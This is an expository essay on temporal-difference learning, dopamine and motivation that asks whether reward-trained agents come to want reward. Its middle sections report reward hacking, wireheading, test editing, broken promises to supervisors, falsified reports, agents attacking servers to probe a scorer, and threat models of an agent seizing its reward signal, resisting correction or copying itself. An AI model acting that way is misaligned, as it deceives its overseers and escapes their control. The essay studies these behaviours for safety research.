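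Rats from the exploratory line learned to run to the lever, while rats from the other line learned to run to the tray. Both lines learned at about the same rate, so the lever seemed to predict food equally well for both. But the lever itself was more rewarding to the exploratory line. Rats from both lines poked their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly without food, though the effect was stronger in the exploratory line.

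Dopamine release was recorded in the nucleus accumbens of five rats from each line over six sessions. In the rats that approached the lever, the dopamine response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank. In the rats that approached the tray, neither response changed significantly. Eleven ordinary rats, six of which approached the lever and five the tray, showed the same difference. If dopamine release were simply a TD error, it should have moved from the food to the lever in both lines.

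The researchers also gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors before each of the first seven sessions. The drug suppressed approach to both the lever and the tray. In the eighth session, without the drug, the tray-approaching rats did as well as rats that had never had it, so they had learned while on the drug. The lever-approaching rats still did not approach the lever normally.

Flagel and colleagues concluded that rats need dopamine to learn to find a cue attractive, but not for every kind of learning that a cue predicts reward. One way to reconcile this with TD is to suppose that the tray-approaching rats relied on a world-model ("the lever means food in the tray"), while the others relied on a cached value attached to the lever. TD would then describe one kind of learner, or one of several learning systems in each animal.

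Later experiments complicate this division. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* (2019) attributes learning of both kinds of approach to one type of dopamine receptor, and the cue's attraction more specifically to another. *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* (2015) examined animals whose dopamine neurons lacked a receptor that helps them fire in bursts. These animals were worse at learning which actions bring reward, but they still learned to approach the cue or the food. If bursts made a cue attractive, approach to the cue should have been impaired too.

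### Wanting without liking

The lever's attraction is an example of what Kent Berridge calls "wanting" or incentive salience, the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on an animal. In *Dissecting components of reward* (2009), Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge distinguish wanting from "liking", the pleasure of the reward, and from learning which cues predict the reward. Wanting in this sense need not be conscious, and it can conflict with what a person sincerely says they want.

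Researchers assess liking in rats from facial reactions, such as licking their lips after tasting sugar. Wyvell and Berridge reported in 2000 that injecting amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into rats' nucleus accumbens strengthened a cue's power to make them seek sugar but did not increase their liking reactions.

McClure, Daw and Montague argued in *A computational substrate for incentive salience* (2003) that one model can include both wanting and prediction errors. In it, TD learning supplies the values, and the dopamine signal that trains them also makes actions leading to higher value more likely. Suppose a rat can stay put, with an error of 0, or move towards food, with an error of 2. If it chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1, it moves 88 per cent of the time. A drug that halves the dopamine signal lowers this to 73 per cent, so the rat acts as if it wanted the food less,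 even though its stored values have not changed.

Learned values explain wanting that comes from past experience, but an animal's wanting can also change with the state of its body. For instance, an animal short of salt may suddenly seek something it used to avoid. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, therefore proposed that each time an animal meets a cue, the cue's learned value combines with the animal's current state to determine how strongly the cue attracts it. The same stored value can therefore produce a stronger or weaker attraction.

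TD learning has no separate term for liking. The closest is reward, but liking a taste is not the same as benefiting from the food. Peter Dayan suggested in 2022 that liking is an early estimate of something's long-run worth, which the brain can revise later. For example, sweetness is immediate evidence that food is nutritious, while digestion provides better evidence much later.

Suppose the taste of a food gives the animal a provisional credit of 3. If the food turns out to be worth 3, no correction follows. If it is an artificial sweetener worth 0, a later correction of −3 cancels the credit. The total matches the food's worth in both cases, but the early credit helps the animal learn which action led to the food. An animal could then like a food without wanting it much, because the food can taste good but have little long-run value. This theory of what liking is for still needs evidence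 that the brain makes such corrections.

### Looking back for causes

A TD learner predicts what will follow a cue. Jeong and colleagues argued in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022) that animals instead start from the reward and work out what came before it. They reported that dopamine release contradicted TD and agreed with their model in eight tests. In one, mice received sugar water at random times. A standard TD model predicts that the dopamine response to the sugar will be largest at the start, when the mice least expect it, but the response grew with experience.

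*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) gives the equations for the adjusted net contingency of causal relation (ANCCR) model. In the model, an animal keeps a memory trace of each cue, which fades with time. The model compares the average strength of this trace when rewards arrive with its average strength at all times. If the trace of a bell averages 0.8 at rewards and 0.2 overall, the difference of 0.6 suggests that the bell is related to the rewards. If the bell rings constantly, the two averages are the same and the difference is 0.

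The two approaches also differ on how spacing affects learning. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse that gets a reward every ten minutes learns about ten times as much from each one as a mouse that gets a reward every minute, so both learn about the same amount in an hour. This rule held over a twentyfold range in the number of experiences. It follows naturally from learning that looks back from each reward. In TD, the step size $\alpha$ is a free setting, so it can be made to grow with the gap to fit the result, but TD doesn't explain why it should.

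A 2025 experiment by Qian and colleagues favours the forward-looking view. Suppose a reward follows every ring of a bell, and the experimenter then adds an equal number of extra rewards. Every ring still leads to a reward, but only half of the rewards now follow a ring. The experiment compared giving the extra rewards without warning and giving them after a second cue. The original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both cases, so a learner that only looked back from rewards to the cues before them should lose interest in the original cue equally.

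Qian and colleagues found that unannounced extra rewards weakened the original association between cue and reward more than extra rewards announced by a second cue did. TD learning can explain this. Unannounced rewards raise the value of the time spent waiting, so the original cue is less of an improvement when it appears. When a second cue announces the extra rewards, that cue takes up some of this value.

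*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) disputes this conclusion. Animals may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly interchangeable. If so, every reward that follows the second cue also helps preserve the first cue's link to the reward, while a reward that follows neither cue weakens both links. ANCCR could then produce the same result. This reply is plausible, but it depends on how much the animals confuse the two cues, which the original comparison did not measure.

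*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) examined a loop between dopamine neurons and cells in the nucleus accumbens that could represent value. When researchers stimulated those cells, the dopamine neurons responded roughly as if they were computing $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$.

Because of the discount factor, the expression is slightly below zero when the value stays constant at $V$. It equals $-(1-\gamma)V$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a constant value of 1 gives −0.1 and a value of 2 gives −0.2. As this predicts, the dopamine response settled below its baseline during long stimulation, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. This is good evidence that the circuit can compute a TD error. It doesn't show that TD learning explains everything animals learn about cues, and the spacing result still needs an explanation.

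### Repetition, and more than one horizon

Some dopamine signals may teach without involving reward at all. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to respond to different sounds by moving in different directions. In the tail of the striatum, the rear end of a large structure deep in the brain that has the nucleus accumbens at its lower front, dopamine reflected how unexpected a movement was, given what the mouse usually did after that sound. One can write such a rule for the strength $H$ of a habit:

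$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,1 - H(s,a)\,]$$

The rule applies to the action the mouse takes. If the mouse turns left after a sound and that habit has a strength of 0.3, the error is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the strength rises to 0.37 whether or not the mouse gets a reward.

A mouse that learned only by this rule would strengthen bad habits as readily as good ones. Greenstreet and colleagues found that the signal alone could not support learning from reward, but that it could stabilise responses that reward prediction errors had already reinforced. The resulting habit motivates the mouse in the functional sense, but it contains no estimate of the action's outcome.

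Other findings challenge the idea that an animal has a single discount factor. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* (2020) describes one neuron in a monkey whose activity fitted $\gamma = 0.66$ and another that fitted $\gamma = 0$, meaning that only the next reward counted. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports that dopamine signals in rats had longer time horizons towards the bottom of the striatum and shorter ones towards the top and outer side. Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards, and that a neuron's discounting in one task correlated with its discounting in another.

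An animal that values rewards over several time horizons can reverse its preference between two rewards when both are delayed equally. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a TD model out of many small learners with different discount factors. For example, an animal might average the values from just two learners, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. A reward of 1 now is worth 1, while a reward of 1.3 one step later is worth $1.3 \times 0.7 = 0.91$, so the animal takes the smaller reward. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth 0.175 and 0.204, so the animal prefers the larger one. With a single discount factor, adding the same delay to both options would never reverse the choice. The model therefore explains a form of impatience, often seen in people and animals, that standard TD can't.

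### How far TD explains animal motivation

The ideal test of whether learned values motivate an animal would change only the value signal at the moment of choice. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) came close to this in mice that were making choices about images. The mice's dopamine neurons signalled the expected value before the outcome and the prediction error afterwards. Changing dopamine with a laser when the reward arrived affected learning, but changing it when the image appeared did not. In that task, the brief dopamine signal seems to have reflected the expected value without guiding the choice.

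The evidence therefore supports TD learning better as an account of how some cues and actions gain value than as a full account of why an animal acts. Bodily needs, the effort required, habits and knowledge of which events lead to which outcomes can all change an animal's behaviour while its cached values stay the same. The evidence is also about animal brains, so it can't show that a program trained with the same equation has wants like an animal's.

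## Does an agent trained on reward come to want reward?

Suppose a person trains a robot to tidy a room. Each time the robot drops a piece of trash into the can, the person presses a button that sends it a reward of 1. Training might produce a robot that heads for trash and has no concept of the button, one that understands the button but still heads for trash, or one that heads for the button. Reward has shaped all three, but only the third pursues reward. If the button is out of reach during training, all three could earn the same score.

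Offering the robot a choice between trash and reward would show whether it wants reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. An agent is wireheading if it pursues the reward signal itself instead of the outcomes its designers meant the signal to mark.

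### What reward reinforces

Alex Turner, who wrote his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks training is unlikely to produce agents that care mainly about reward. He reasons that updates based on reward make certain actions more likely in certain situations by strengthening whatever in the agent produced them.

His example is someone eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit goes to thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and to the habit of lifting the slice. The reward doesn't produce the thought of activating one's reward circuitry, but if the person had already been thinking it, that thought would get credit too, and over time they might come to care about reward for its own sake.

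The tidying robot's network is likewise processing trash when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its responses to trash. If the robot later learns how the button works, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would make it stop tidying. Turner suspects this is why people usually don't wirehead.

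One objection is that training selects for high reward, and so for agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making them aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as strongly as one that seeks reward. By the same reasoning, though, a high score is no evidence against reward-seeking either.

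Another objection comes from the convergence theorems for methods such as Q-learning. The theorems' conditions include trying every action in every state. If the button gives more reward than tidying, an agent that meets these conditions will learn to press it. Turner accepts this but denies that the theorems apply to agents in the real world, where trying every action at least once would soon be fatal. Most people don't cross the world to take cocaine, however rewarding it would be, because they have never tried it.

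Turner does expect generally intelligent agents to care about reward, but as a weaker, secondary value. He agrees that a robot that hit the button by chance early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and he advises keeping the button away until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free methods that train a policy directly. He also said he had not yet analysed language models, which learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. This matters because a model trained on text about reward may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

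### An agent and its editor

Byrnes reached a similar view about agents that plan with a world-model. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes such a system as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them. In TD learning terms, the desires are the learned values and the demon is the update rule. The update rule takes in the reward signal and how strongly the agent desired what just happened. If the agent desired an outcome by 10 points and the reward was −5, the update rule lowers the desire. It has no understanding of the world, so it relies on heuristics, such as crediting whatever the agent was thinking about at the time.

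The agent and the demon together may come close to maximising reward, but the agent itself wants things like food, friendship or a tidy room. It uses these desires to evaluate plans, because it can't query the reward function about a plan it has only imagined. So the agent comes to want reward only if its world-model contains the concept of reward and the demon gives that concept credit.

Timing makes an agent less likely to come to want reward. If credit goes mainly to what came just before a surprise, the reward signal arrives too late to get much credit. In the three-room corridor, TD learning raised the value of the rooms that led to the reward, but the moment after the reward, when the agent could notice the reward's arrival, kept a value of 0 because nothing followed it.

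Learning also stops once the agent can predict the reward. A child learns that candy is good, and years later learns that certain brain signals accompany the pleasure of eating it. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals attractive, as in blocking. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers" because the first desire that predicts a reward well stays in place.

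Finally, the demon may favour simple sensory patterns, such as the taste of candy, over abstract ideas, such as "my reward signal", that take a good deal of knowledge to form. Byrnes bases this on a guess about the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional reactions, and says he is still confused about how it works.

An agent could still come to want reward, since an unexpected reward could arrive while it happens to be thinking about reward. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is wanting more reward all else being equal, from a strong one, which is caring about nothing else. An agent that values a burst of reward signal at 2 and a friendship at 5 has a weak drive. It would take the burst if it had to give up nothing, but it wouldn't give up the friendship. An agent with a strong drive would give up the friendship for any burst, however small.

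If wireheading means pursuing pleasure, almost everyone has the weak drive to wirehead and almost no one has the strong one, though Byrnes doubts that pleasure is quite the same thing as the brain's reward signal. He still advises against controlling a robot with a literal reward button, because the robot might want to grab it.

### The case that a capable agent would seize the signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reach the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* about an agent that has to work out its goal using rewards as evidence. Every reward the tidying robot has received so far followed both a piece of trash landing in the can and a signal from the button. The robot could conclude either that the tidy room satisfied the person or that the act of sending the reward did. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because someone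 or something must send every reward the robot receives.

A robot that plans ahead has good reason to find out which is right. Suppose tidying earns 0.8 per step, because the person sometimes forgets to press the button. If only the signal counts, the robot could earn 1 per step by pressing the button itself. Suppose the robot has 10,000 steps left and sees a 1 per cent chance that only the signal counts. Testing the button means giving up about one step of tidying, or 0.8, while the expected gain is about $0.01 \times 0.2 \times 10{,}000 = 20$. So the robot runs the test. The button works, because its designers wired it to, and the robot now has evidence that it can get reward without picking up any trash.

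Once the robot controls the signal, the main threat to its future reward is a person who might take the button back. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion needs further assumptions. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, these include that the agent has a rich enough range of actions, which internet access might provide, and that an advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest it could win.

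Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies and have concerns about all of them. One is myopia, or planning only a short way ahead. If the robot looked ahead only 10 steps, the test would have an expected gain of 0.02, far less than the reward the robot would give up to run it. But such a robot would be no use for long projects. The other remedies include imitating people, avoiding risk and inferring the goal from what people do.

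### Planning, exploration and continued learning

The two sides have different agents in mind. The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe plans to get as much reward as it can, but is uncertain where the reward comes from. Once it learns that the button sends reward, it has a reason to press it. Turner's agent has learned to respond to trash, so learning about the button doesn't change what it wants. Byrnes's agent may plan just as well as Cohen's, but it scores its plans using learned desires, which may or may not include a desire for reward.

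A designer can also choose how a planner scores its plans. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend "current-RF optimization", in which the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. Suppose that function gives 1 for each piece of trash collected. One plan collects 5 pieces, while another collects none but rewrites the function so that it outputs 100. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive chooses the rewrite, because 100 is more than 5, but an agent that uses its current function scores the rewrite at 0 and collects the trash. This second agent might still give the function false input, for instance by holding a picture of a full trash can in front of the camera.

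Turner's argument also requires that the agent doesn't discover the signal by chance while exploring. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes simulated agents that received reward for keeping their bodily needs satisfied and had an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use this action and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have been optimal under the same reward. They had learned to repeat an action that brought reward quickly, not to maximise reward.

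The paper then used an automated search to find the set of drives that best served the designer's goal, with no reset available during the search. When a new agent with those drives got a free reset action, it did worse than an agent trained on the task reward alone. A reward function chosen for good results in one environment can therefore fail once the environment contains a shortcut, though we can't infer from agents this simple what a capable planner would decide.

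Finally, discovering the signal changes the agent's values only if the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent with a training cut-off stops learning from reward once people deploy it, while a continual learner, such as a person, acts and learns at the same time. If the tidying robot's values are frozen, pressing the button by accident doesn't change them. If the robot is still learning, with a step size of 0.5 and only the next reward counting, three accidental presses raise the value of pressing from 0 to 0.875, above the 0.8 for tidying, so the robot starts choosing the button.

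### Too close a fit, or too loose

If the demon keeps working, the agent's desires fit the reward ever more closely, including the reward's flaws. If it stops, they may not fit well enough. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses this dilemma for a future AI that plans with a world-model and keeps updating its desires by something like TD learning, as Byrnes thinks the brain does.

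If part of the reward comes from people's feedback, an agent whose desires fit that reward very closely may want to force people to give good feedback. This is specification gaming, and Byrnes counts wireheading as a special case of it. One response is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point while letting it keep learning facts.

Stopping early would help only if the agent learned the desires its designers intended before it learned to exploit the reward. Byrnes doubts that it would. The agent might learn "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Both require it to model what other people believe, but people react visibly when they catch someone misleading them, so he expects the agent to learn about getting caught first. The agent would then have the wrong desire from the beginning, and stopping early would preserve it.

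More selective methods might work better, and Byrnes thinks human compassion depends on one. On his account, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present, then applies what it has learned to absent people without retraining on those cases. So a person who could betray an absent friend without consequences doesn't gradually learn that betrayal is fine. An AI whose reward depended only on visible behaviour would learn that breaking rules is fine each time it broke one and no one noticed.

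An agent could also protect its own desires. Byrnes, for example, never smokes so that he won't come to want cigarettes. An intelligent agent therefore doesn't have to let reward determine its desires. This helps designers if the agent already wants what they intended, but if it doesn't, it would have the same reason to avoid correction.

Stopping the updates also causes problems. The desires that become fixed depend on the order of the agent's experiences, and perhaps even on the random numbers used in training. The more serious problem is what Byrnes calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a bundle of associations, which can conflict in new situations. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be helpful. People think such questions over and keep checking how they feel. An AI with a fixed desire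 and no human social instincts would have no similar feelings to check. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

A reader of Byrnes's essay replied that language models already reason well about unusual moral cases, using intuitions picked up from human writing. Byrnes had already addressed this point in the essay, arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases aren't really new to the models. He proposes no solution to the dilemma. He tends to expect blatant failures from desires that stop updating, but admits he has no crisp argument for this.

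### Letting users adjust the reward

David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton proposed changing the reward as the agent learns. In their 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they imagine a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. The reward could depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps if they want to get fitter, or on their exam results if they want to learn Spanish.

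Users would also say how satisfied they were, and their feedback would retrain the reward network. One simple version is a weighted sum of measurements $x_i$:

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n$$

The agent learns to increase $r$, while feedback adjusts the weights. Silver and Sutton describe this as two-level optimisation, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it. A little human judgement could then direct a lot of learning. Silver said on a podcast that an agent making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change course, though he also said getting this right would take an enormous amount of research.

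Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and the sleep score by drugging the user. An agent given five years to teach someone Spanish could amass money and bribe the examiner. He argues that adjusting the weights on these measures doesn't help if every setting rewards some dangerous plan. User feedback doesn't solve the problem either, he argues, because the agent can get better feedback by coercing the user.

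He also objects that feedback arrives too late for some plans. If people notice a bad plan and can reverse it, they can correct the agent. But if the agent copies itself to another computer or rewrites its own reward function, a later update may not undo the damage.

Byrnes's examples show what would score well, not what a trained agent would want. He accepts that an agent's desires needn't settle on the reward signal, and his objection doesn't require them to, because an agent that values high step counts could shake the tracker without having any concept of reward. But the agent would have to think of such tricks in advance and have values that favour them. Silver's correction mechanism is plausible when harm builds up slowly and visibly, and Byrnes agrees that switching an agent off and retraining it works today. They disagree about agents capable enough to plan around the feedback. Byrnes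 thinks a safe reward function probably exists but that no one yet knows what it is.

### Do language models pursue the grader?

Turner argues that an agent has no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. This argument is weaker for language models, because they learn about rewards and grading from text before reinforcement learning starts. In much of their reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, for instance by running tests on its code.

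Training can increase cheating without making a model want reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later models exploited flaws in their tasks 32 to 170 per cent more often than the earlier ones. At those rates, a model that exploited flaws in 10 per cent of its attempts before training would do so in 13 to 27 per cent afterwards. The paper suggests that the models may have practised similar exploits in coding tasks during training. If they did, habit would be enough to explain the increase.

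Experiments that let a model set its own reward are similarly ambiguous. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), models answered questions and then graded their own answers. When the grade determined the reward, average reward approached the maximum of 1.0 while accuracy stayed low. When models graded themselves under the same prompts but the grade had no effect on reward, reward still tracked accuracy. Control over the reward therefore caused much of the inflation, although the amount varied with the task. But when the grade determined the reward, higher grades always earned more reward, so training would have reinforced them even in a model with no concept of reward.

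In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether training a model to follow rules would stop it from learning to break them for reward. They used gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model, and first trained some copies to follow rules that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the copies trained on the rules also learned to cheat.

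Another experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers 82 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent, and the copies with rules 60 per cent. After 120 steps the rates were about the same. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the copies with rules first argued that the rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Training on reward had led the copies to give harmful answers despite their rules, but they usually argued about what the rules allowed, which one would not expect from a model openly chasing reward.

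OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. If the style changes between copies to match the grader's supposed preference, the model is following the grader more than the user. The documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early tests, models that learned one party's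 preference often assumed that others shared it.

If a style appears at a rate of $p_1$ when the grader prefers it and $p_2$ when the grader prefers the alternative, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds stops changes near 0 or 100 per cent from looking too small, so a rise from 50 to 60 per cent counts about the same as one from 90 to 93.

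To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the larger gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The team attributes this to weak training, not to the method.

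They then tested four snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots more often favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. How they ranked the other three changed little. The trend was clear on some evaluations and mixed on others.

In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to complete its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

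| Snapshot | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A simple drive to finish tasks can't explain the late snapshot's results, because the snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result.

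Training that rewards cheating also made models more responsive to the grader. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tests by editing them. Its preference for the grader's style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another publicly available model, the figure rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain the change.

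Some models also represent the grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about the grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

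The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, while Turner's claim was about agents that value reward mainly and for its own sake. The late o3 snapshot usually left its task undone when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This comes close to choosing reward over the task, but the test can't show why the model wanted the grader's approval.

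## What happens when the agent's knowledge changes but its values do not?

The models that Højmark and colleagues tested changed their behaviour after learning new facts about their grader. An agent that acts on cached values may instead keep behaving as before, like the model-free rat that still turned left after the reward on the left dropped from 4 to 1.

### A penalty at the end of the corridor

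After training, the three-room corridor has values of 0.81 for room A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Suppose the agent's only decision is in A, where it can walk to the end or leave by a side door for a reward of 0. It chooses to walk to the end. Someone then changes the reward for leaving C from 1 to −1, carries the agent to C and lets it discover the new reward.

With a step size of 0.5, the value of C drops from 1 to 0 on the first exit, then to −0.5 and −0.75, approaching −1. The values of A and B stay the same because TD(0) updates only the value of the state the agent has just left. Eligibility traces wouldn't help, since the agent didn't pass through A or B on its way to C. Back in A, the agent compares 0.81 with 0 and sets out again.

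An agent that recomputes its values with a world-model needs no more experience. If leaving C costs 1, then B is worth −0.9 and setting out from A is worth −0.81, so it takes the side door. The caching agent gets there by walking:

| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the original training | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After many exits from C alone | 0.81 | 0.9 | −1 |
| After 1 more walk from A | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |
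| After 2 more walks | 0.405 | −0.45 | −1 |
| After 3 more walks | 0 | −0.675 | −1 |
| Recomputed with a world-model | −0.81 | −0.9 | −1 |

It pays the penalty three more times before walking stops looking better than leaving.

An agent in between might store state values but use a model to look one step ahead. Suppose it can turn back in B. In A, it sees the old value of B and sets out, but once it reaches B, it sees the new value of C and turns back.

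Psychologists ran tests like this long before anyone wrote down the TD rule. They trained an animal, changed the outcome away from the place where it had to choose, and then watched what it chose before it could learn anything more.

### Mazes, levers and spoiled food

In an experiment published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards. On day 12, after a single rewarded run, the third group made about as few errors as the rats that had found food all along.

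A TD(0) learner would have had nothing to learn from for ten days, and its first reward would have changed only the value of the last choice. With long eligibility traces, it would have credited every turn on the rewarded run, but that includes the wrong turns. The rats had apparently learned the layout without food, which Tolman called latent learning. (The unrewarded rats did improve a little before day 11, so getting out of the maze may have been a small reward in itself.)

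*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a simpler version by Gonzalez and Diamond (1960), which is almost the corridor in reverse. Rats walked down a hallway to an empty box. The experimenters later put them straight into the same box, now full of food. The next time the rats were in the hallway, they ran. They had never received a reward for going down it, so a table of cached values would still have had zeros for the hallway.

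Devaluation experiments make the outcome worse instead of better. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while another kind arrived for free. Then, with the lever absent, they made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. When the lever came back, pressing it produced no food, so the rats couldn't learn from new outcomes. Rats that had become ill after eating the earned food pressed less than rats that had become ill after eating the free food. Both groups were equally ill, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference. The rats must have connected pressing with a particular food.

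Training can remove this flexibility. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after the food was devalued, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing. This would be expected if a cached value had replaced a prediction of the food, but also if pressing had become a habit that grows by repetition and has no value attached. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

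How far the action is from the food matters too. In *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan discusses a 1995 experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned a chain of two actions that ended in a food pellet. The experimenters then tested some of the rats hungry and others full, without giving them pellets. The full rats performed the first action as often as the hungry ones but the second much less. If they had earlier tasted the pellets while full, they performed the first action less as well.

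This looks like the agent that sets out from A and turns round in B, but looking one step ahead isn't enough to explain it. Tasting the pellets changed the first action even though the rats had not performed it again, so that action must have depended on an estimate of the pellets' worth, which was out of date until the rats tasted them. The second action responded to fullness directly. A full rat can therefore know that an action leads to food and still work for the food, because it hasn't yet learned what that food is worth when it is full.

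It is much less clear whether people form habits as Adams's rats did. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation by overtraining them. Two used a task in which people avoided something unpleasant, one used a task with rewards, and two tried to replicate the only published study that had found the effect. People have habits outside the laboratory, but a few sessions of button-pressing may be too little to create one, or participants may keep paying attention to what the experimenter has just told them.

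### The two-step task

A devaluation test gives one result per subject, so Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, built a task that repeats a similar test many times. Seventeen people did 201 trials each. On every trial, a person chose one of two symbols, and each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen otherwise. On that screen the person chose again, between two options with different chances of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning them.

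Trials where the first choice leads to the unusual screen and the person then wins help distinguish planning from simply repeating rewarded choices. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, lands on the screen that usually follows the right one, and wins, which raises that screen's value by 0.5. A planner multiplies this increase by each symbol's chance of leading to that screen, so left gains $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ and right gains $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. The planner should now be more likely to pick right, while a learner that only reinforces what it did before a win becomes more likely to pick left.

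The participants did some of both. They tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect depended on whether the usual screen had appeared. Both results were well beyond chance for the group. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model in which each person's choices follow a weighted average of cached and planned values. The median weights were 61 per cent for cached values and 39 per cent for planned ones.

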